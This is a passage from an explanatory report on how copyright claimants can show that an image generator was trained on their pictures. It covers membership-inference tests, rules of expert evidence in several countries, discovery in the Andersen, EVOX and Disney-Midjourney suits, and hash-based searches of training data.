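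Rule 707 would rarely affect LiRA even if the courts adopted it. The photographer needs an expert to train the reference models and explain the score, and Rule 702 already applies to an expert who relies on AI. Rule 707 would matter if she had no expert, for example if she uploaded her picture to a website advertised as detecting AI training and printed out the result. The revised draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that predicts whether a picture was in the training data would probably qualify, so she would ordinarily have to find an expert.

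For now, the law on such a printout is less clear. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that no federal rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating an AI system's conclusion. Bellin would treat such statements as hearsay, under the rule that generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Some could still be admitted under the rule's many exceptions.

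### England

English civil courts control expert evidence under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules and have no close equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing. The photographer needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, and the court must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the person paying her. The judge can order both sides to share one expert, or direct opposing experts to meet and list the points they agree on.

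A judge normally decides a copyright claim without a jury, so weaknesses in the test are more likely to reduce the result's weight than to make it inadmissible. The greater risk for the photographer is that the judge refuses permission to rely on it because the test would cost too much or the developer's records would be better evidence.

The English decision that seems to count most against LiRA is *R v T* (2010), a criminal case. An expert had compared a shoe mark at a murder scene with the defendant's trainers. He estimated how common the sole pattern, size and wear were, turned each estimate into a likelihood ratio, and multiplied them to get about 100. In his report, he called this "moderate" scientific support and left out the calculation.

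The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the figures on how common such shoes were were not reliable enough for the calculation, and that experts should use this kind of formula only for DNA and any other field with equally reliable statistics. It also objected that the expert had not disclosed the method to the jury. Many forensic statisticians criticised the judgment because a likelihood ratio is a sound way to reason about evidence even when the numbers are uncertain, as long as the expert is open about the uncertainty.

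The hypothetical score of 43 for the crowded market is not far from the ratio of 100 in *R v T*. Whether the same objection applies depends on how the expert obtained the two curves. If she repeated a cheap fine-tuning run many times with and without the picture, she has measured the losses, and the other side can check them. If she guessed how Midjourney trains its models and built reference models on that guess, her score has much the same weakness as the shoe estimates in *R v T*. A civil judge sitting without a jury could distinguish that case, but would probably still ask what data the ratio is based on.

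### Germany

Germany is one civil-law country in which judges evaluate evidence freely. Section 286 of its Code of Civil Procedure requires the court to decide, from all the proceedings and evidence, whether it is convinced that a fact is true. No rule sets the weight of a scientific test, and the court holds no separate hearing on whether the test's method is reliable enough to be considered. The judge must give reasons for the conclusion in the judgment.

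The court normally appoints the expert itself. If the photographer commissions her own LiRA report, the court treats it as part of her argument, although the judge can't ignore a serious technical point in it. Her report may persuade the court to appoint an expert, who could then ask for the model access that she never had.

German civil courts apply a higher standard of proof than American or English ones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires enough certainty for practical purposes to remove reasonable doubts, though not absolute certainty. If the evidence showed a 63% chance that the developer had copied a picture without a licence, an American or English court could find for the photographer on that point, but a German court probably would not. However, when a claimant can't know the facts and the defendant easily can, German courts may require the defendant to give a detailed account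 instead of a bare denial. A positive test could help the photographer persuade the court to require one.

### From the complaint to the trial

A result that could not win a trial may still help earlier in the case. To survive an early motion to dismiss in the United States, the photographer must allege facts that make her claim plausible. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court explained that plausibility requires more than a sheer possibility but not a probability. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and does not yet apply Rule 702. A result from even a weak prompt-based test such as SD-MIA could therefore add some support to a complaint that also describes a crawler's visits to her website. Her lawyer would still need to describe the result fairly, including how many pictures the test did not flag.

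A membership test may be most useful during disclosure, which Americans call discovery. Each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. A positive result for 40 particular pictures gives the photographer a concrete reason to ask for the download logs and filtering records for those 40. It could also help her challenge an incomplete answer. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a September 2026 hearing at which Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me". The small number was enough to raise doubt in that case, but a claimant given a more believable list could use test results to argue that it is incomplete.

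Disclosure can also make a better test possible. The photographer could ask the court to let her expert measure the loss inside a closed service, on the company's own computers and under a confidentiality order. If the company still has its training set, the expert can search that instead and doesn't need the membership test. The test is most valuable if the company has lost or deleted the records. Federal courts can penalise a party that fails to keep electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit.

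Courts outside the United States have similar but usually narrower powers. An English court can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins. German copyright law lets a rights holder seek documents or an inspection when infringement is sufficiently probable. This is easier to show than what is required at the end of the case, when the judge must be convinced that infringement occurred.

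Summary judgment is a much more serious obstacle for the photographer. An American developer can ask the judge to end the case without a trial by arguing that there is no real evidence it used her pictures. She then needs evidence that a reasonable jury could accept and that the court could admit at trial. If her case depends on LiRA and the judge excludes her expert under Rule 702, she may lose at this stage. She is also unlikely to win summary judgment herself using the test, because a credible report from the developer's expert would leave a factual dispute for a jury to decide.

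At trial, the photographer has to show that the developer more likely than not copied her picture, and the court considers the test alongside the other evidence. At SD-MIA's best published rates, a flag multiplies the odds of copying by only about 3.3, so her other evidence would have to put the probability above about 23% for the flag to raise it above 50%. A flag from the base-checkpoint test on a fine-tuned model could supply most of the evidence she needs, if the test's error rates hold for the disputed model.

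Judges do not have to decide a case by multiplying odds. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the English Court of Appeal rejected a purely mathematical approach to the balance of probabilities and said that the judge must actually be persuaded that the event happened. An expert can explain how much a flag should change the odds, but she should leave the starting odds to the court, because they depend on matters outside her expertise, such as whether to believe a witness about where the picture was posted.

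### What an expert report would have to contain

The expert should first define the claim she is testing. "The developer trained on this file" is a different claim from "the developer trained on some copy of this picture", and a test based on loss can probably support only the second. She should also state the exact version of the model, which captions she used and how she got them.

She should write the protocol before she sees any scores for the disputed pictures. It should fix the noise levels, the number of noise draws, the design of the reference models, the threshold and the number of repetitions. She can try settings on other pictures first, but the report should describe those trials. Depositing the protocol with the court or with both sides' lawyers would show that she did not change it afterwards.

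The expert's report should list every picture she tested, with its score, including those the test did not flag. If the photographer chose 50 pictures out of 1,000, the expert should explain how. A developer that discovers unreported tests can argue that the expert stopped when she got the answer she wanted.

Her non-members should match the disputed pictures as closely as possible. Unpublished frames from the same shoots are a good choice if she exports all the files the same way and confirms that nobody put the frames online. She should check whether a classifier can separate the two groups without using the disputed model, and remove any images that model may have generated. The report should also identify who chose the comparison pictures.

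The expert's report should state the false-positive rate as a count with a margin of error. No false alarms among 300 independent non-members would support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, but supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-members with no false alarms. Three false alarms among 300 would give an estimate of 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the true-positive rate were 44%, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 44 at the estimated false-positive rate but only about 15 at 2.9%. A cautious expert would give the court both figures.

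She also needs to show that these rates apply to the disputed model. For a fine-tuned model, she can report how the test performed across several plausible training recipes. For a large commercial generator, she should say that she measured the rate across many pictures on one model, not across many training runs. Omitting this limitation could damage her credibility more than disclosing it.

Finally, the other side must be able to repeat the work, so the expert should hand over her code, random seeds, reference models, image files and logs, under a confidentiality order if necessary. The draft note to Rule 707 has a useful list of checks, even though the rule has stalled. Furman includes among them whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. Being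 able to answer those questions also prepares the expert for most of what she will face under Rule 702.

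## How is training use being shown in the image lawsuits?

The artists and companies suing over image generators in the United States have mostly relied on simpler evidence than a membership test. They have searched a public index of web images and pointed to the generators' output. Once their cases reached discovery, some obtained the training data itself.

### Searching the public index

Three artists filed the first of these suits, a proposed class action called *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023. One of them, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, looked up her name on Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the LAION collection, and said the results included some of her registered works. The defendants replied that she should have to identify each registered work that Stability had used.

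In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Andersen's search as enough for her claim against Stability to proceed. LAION's creators had scraped five billion images, so Judge William Orrick thought it plausible that they had collected all her registered works that were online. When the defendants objected that the results pages showed hundreds of pictures without identifying the artists, Orrick answered that they could test her claim in discovery. He dismissed the copyright claims of the other two artists, who had not registered their pictures.

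The artists then filed a longer complaint with more plaintiffs. Midjourney argued that each artist had to name the particular registered works it had trained on. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* of August 2024, Orrick ruled that the artists did not need that much detail at this stage, given the size of the LAION datasets. He also gave weight to pictures that Midjourney had generated from prompts containing the artists' names and that resembled their work. Some of the works the artists compared with these pictures were unregistered and could not support a copyright claim, but they could still make it more plausible that Midjourney had trained on the artists' pictures. Orrick left the question of whether the artists could prove it for summary judgment.

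The developer may have filtered out a picture that appears in the index, so an entry there does not prove the picture was used in training. In a joint letter to the court (*Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, 2025), the artists quoted Midjourney's statement that it filtered two LAION datasets "to prepare a dataset of desirable images for use in training". They wanted the name and threshold of every filter, and the models it was used for. Midjourney replied that their question had not covered filters.

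If the filters kept a quarter of the listed pictures, a typical picture in the index would have at most a 25% chance of having been used, though a filter for attractive images might favour a professional photographer's work. Searching the index by name may also return other people's pictures. A photographer can reduce this error by searching for her own web address instead, though this would still miss copies on other sites.

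The index also affected which data the artists could obtain. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a magistrate judge ruled in June 2025 that Midjourney's other training datasets were not relevant to the copyright claims as the artists had written them. The artists could ask again only if they explained concretely how those datasets' content would help them answer the fair-use defence. A photographer whose pictures reached Midjourney through one of the other datasets would get little help from this case.

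Claimants can have trouble starting a case when there is no public index of the training data. In late August 2025, a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) uses the ruling to illustrate how hard it is to prove that a developer used a work when it keeps its training data secret. Image claimants will increasingly face the same difficulty if developers rely on private collections instead of LAION.

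### Expert evidence in Andersen

The *Andersen* experts have not yet reported. According to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, opening expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, responses on January 25, 2027, and replies on March 11. Judge Orrick will hear the motions for class certification and summary judgment on September 29, 2027. He granted this extension over Stability's opposition and wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

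Parties usually exchange expert reports privately, so the reports may not become public until the parties file their motions, which are due in June 2027. In January 2026 the artists said they needed more time, partly because it was hard to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. Finding one could be even harder for an individual photographer.

A membership test would be awkward to use for class certification. The artists say the class numbers in the millions, and the defendants intend to argue that the case raises too many individual questions to be a class action. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million works the developers had not used. Searching the training data for each work would produce far fewer errors.

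### The EVOX car photographs

EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* puts the number of photographs at 100,000 or more. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) puts it at about 104,000, all of which EVOX says were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion.

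On October 12, 2026, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. Stability argues that the training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late, because Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, more than three years before the complaint. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. The court has not yet ruled, and the hearing is scheduled for January 11, 2027.

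A positive membership result would not answer any of these arguments. The lateness argument relies on the three-year time limit for American copyright claims, which courts in California generally count from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. A publicly searchable index can therefore hurt a claimant, because it makes it easier for a developer to argue that the owner should have found out sooner. A photographer who finds her work in LAION therefore has reason to get legal advice promptly instead of waiting for a better test.

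EVOX's pictures would also be hard to test for membership. Many show similar cars on white backgrounds, and a model may denoise such pictures easily even if it never trained on them. EVOX licenses its photographs, so customers may have posted authorised copies that a crawler could collect. A search of the training data could distinguish photographs of two nearly identical cars and might show which website each file came from.

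### Inferring training from the output

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) contrasts these suits, which focus on what the generator produces, with earlier ones that focused on training. The studios also claim that training infringed their copyrights, and they use the output as evidence.

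In the parties' *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), an early outline of the dispute, the studios argue that Midjourney could not generate their characters, including Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions, so readily without having trained on them. Midjourney responds that it had to train on billions of publicly available images and that this was fair use. It also questions whether the studios own all the rights they claim.

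The studios' inference is very strong, because no generator would produce Shrek by coincidence, but it shows only that Midjourney trained on some pictures of Shrek, not on any particular one. That may be enough for the owner of the character, since even a fan's drawing of Shrek can copy the studio's work. The photographer owns her picture of the street market, not street markets in general, so she has to show that the developer used that picture.

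The studios' *Complaint* also alleged that Midjourney had begun training its unreleased video generator and was therefore "very likely" already infringing. The studios had no output from the generator and inferred this from the company's earlier conduct. A membership test could not have checked the claim without access to the model.

A claimant who relies on output can choose which pictures to show the court. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the studios agreed to identify the prompts behind the generated images in their complaints, but that the court did not make them disclose prompts whose results they left out. The omitted prompts hardly matter for Shrek, because a clear picture of him would not be a coincidence even after a thousand failed attempts. They could matter for a picture that resembles the photographer's market scene, since more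 attempts mean more chances of an accidental match. She should keep a record of every prompt, even if a court might not require her to disclose it.

### Getting the training data

Discovery has given claimants much better evidence than outsiders can collect. The *Joint Case Management Statement* describes what each *Andersen* defendant had handed over by January 2026:

| Defendant | Training data |
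|---|---|
| Midjourney | Relevant data, which it called substantially complete, on hard drives and through Google Cloud |
| Runway | More than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B on hard drives |
| Stability | About 100 terabytes through Amazon's cloud service |
| DeviantArt | None, because it said it had no relevant LAION data |

Having the data files does not necessarily show which model was trained on them. The artists complained that Stability's data came as more than 260,000 objects with no manifest listing their contents, and that Stability would not explain how the files related to particular models. Stability replied that it had produced the data as it normally kept them. An expert could find a photographer's picture in the data without knowing whether Stability had used it for Stable Diffusion 2.0, another model or none.

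The data may also be incomplete. According to figures in the *Getty* judgment, the full LAION-5B collection is about 220 terabytes, much more than either Runway or Stability produced. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since a developer can train on part of the collection or store smaller copies of the pictures. But failing to find a picture in 60 terabytes of data would not prove that it was never used.

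The studios' agreement with Midjourney deals with both problems. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the resulting order, dated September 29, 2026. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy all of that data, including captions and metadata, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. It must also supply a manifest and a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that it has left nothing out, and the person who signs the declaration must be available for questioning.

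The order implements Midjourney's November 2025 choice to use Rule 33(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party answer some written questions by handing over records in which the other side can find the answer. The studios must therefore search the records themselves, but the two sides share the cost of transferring and storing the data.

The photographer can't ask the studios' experts whether Midjourney used her pictures, because the copy of the dataset is for the studios' case. She would need her own lawsuit or another legal route to search it. She could still cite the order as a useful precedent, because it makes it harder for a developer to argue that handing over such a large dataset is impractical.

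### How an expert searches the copy

The simplest search looks for identical files. The expert computes a cryptographic hash of the photographer's file and of every file in the dataset. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, so a match is practically conclusive. But this search will miss her picture if a website resized it or saved it again as a JPEG.

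To find altered copies, the expert can use a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture does. One common version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This produces 64 bits, and a slightly compressed copy will have nearly the same ones. Hashes for a billion pictures take up about 8 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer can compare them all.

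The expert has to decide how many different bits to allow. If the bits of unrelated pictures were like fair coin tosses, the expected number of accidental matches among *N* pictures, allowing up to *d* differences, would be

$$E=\frac{N}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{64}{i}$$

With a billion pictures and a limit of four differences between hashes, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.00004, so even one would be very unlikely. With a limit of ten, the expected number is about ten. Real pictures are less varied than coin tosses, and two photographs of an empty sky could easily have similar hashes. The expert should therefore treat a match as a candidate and compare the pictures themselves.

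Heavy cropping can defeat a perceptual hash. The expert can then use embedding vectors, lists of numbers in which a neural network summarises what a picture looks like. Midjourney has to hand over any such vectors it kept. If the expert can run the network that produced them, she can compute the photographer's vector *u* and rank each dataset vector *v* by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

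A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The top results may include other people's photographs of similar markets, so somebody has to check whether the same passers-by are standing in the same places. The expert can repeat the search with the photographer's picture flipped to find mirrored copies.

Once the expert confirms a match, the metadata may show where the developer got the file, and the manifest should help connect the file to a version of the model. The dataset also contains the caption used in training, which is a required input for several membership tests.

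The search's error rate is easy to measure, unlike that of a membership test on a commercial generator. The expert can take 3,000 random pictures from the dataset, crop, compress and recolour them, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 99% of them, a failed search for the photographer's picture would lower a 50% probability of use to about 1%, provided the dataset is complete and the alterations are realistic.

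### Disclosure laws and presumptions

Neither main disclosure law gives the photographer a list she could search this way. California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires only a high-level summary and doesn't make developers name individual works.

The European Union requires a public summary of training data, and this requirement is already enforceable for newer models. The summary lists heavily scraped domains but not individual pictures. If it named the site that hosts a photographer's portfolio, that would help her argue at the start of a case that her pictures were plausibly used in training.

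Some proposed laws would put more of the burden on developers. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners request a subpoena for training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends in January 2027, doesn't pass it.

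French senators proposed a broader presumption in December 2025. Under their bill, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then rebut the presumption. Both the Senate and the National Assembly must approve the bill for it to become law.

A membership test could become more useful under a law like the French one, because the photographer would not have to prove use with the test alone. A positive result might be enough to make the developer produce its records. A false positive would also do less harm, since a developer with good records could correct it. But if courts accepted very weak tests as an indication, almost anyone could trigger the presumption by testing enough pictures, so courts would need to ask how many the claimant had tested.

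### Where a membership test is still useful

Before a lawsuit, the photographer has no access to private training data, so a test can help her decide whether to spend money on a lawyer. She should search LAION first, because that costs much less than a test and may give a clearer answer. If her pictures are not listed there, a test on a downloadable generator could give some evidence that the developer got them elsewhere. With current methods, that evidence will usually be weak unless she can pool many pictures and has a fair comparison set.

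A developer ordered to disclose its training data may no longer have it. If it deleted the pictures but kept the model, an expert could still test the model. Surviving records would improve the test, because a list of web addresses or captions could identify images that were probably in the training data and help the expert reconstruct how the model was trained. The photographer should also ask when and why the developer deleted the data, since the answer might persuade a court more than a test result that doubles the odds that the photographer's work was used.

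An American court may lack authority over a foreign developer or be unable to enforce an order for its records. If the developer has released its model's weights, an expert can test the model without its cooperation. The studios have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company, over its video generator, and they can obtain output showing famous characters wherever the training data are. The photographer has no such output to rely on, and a positive test would not overcome the territorial limits that ended Getty's training claim in Britain.

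Likelihood-ratio membership tests are probably most useful for anonymous fine-tunes. Someone can anonymously post a model that imitates an illustrator and not keep the training pictures, so there may be nobody to ask for records. If both the fine-tuned model and its base are available, the illustrator can run the base-checkpoint test, which did very well in published experiments. She could include the result when asking the hosting site to remove the model or asking a court to order the site to identify the uploader.

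An expert could also use a membership test to check a sworn manifest, but the result for a single picture would be weak evidence. Suppose that a search of Midjourney's data finds no copy of the photographer's picture, and her expert still puts the probability that it was used in training at 1%. If a test with SD-MIA's best published rates then flagged the picture, that probability would rise only to about 3%. A large omission, such as a whole website, would be easier to detect. The expert could test 5,000 pictures from the missing site and compare their average score with the averages for known members and non-members.

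As with any pooled test, the site's pictures could score higher for reasons unrelated to training. A suspicious result would therefore justify questioning the person who signed the declaration and inspecting the storage logs, but it would not prove the declaration false.

The data produced in these lawsuits could also improve the tests. The studios' experts will have what should be a complete list of the training images for several commercial models, which outside researchers have never had. They could use it to measure how many of those images a test finds. They would need separate access to the models to run any test that uses the loss, because the order described by PayAuthors covers the training data but not the weights.

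Finding suitable non-members would be harder. If Midjourney held back a random sample for its own evaluations, those pictures would be ideal. Pictures that its filters rejected would be less suitable, because they may be uglier, blurrier or more often watermarked than the pictures used for training. The experts would also need to check that the rejected pictures had no copies in the training data. Even with good non-members, they would be measuring an average false-positive rate over many pictures, and the rate for any one picture could be different.
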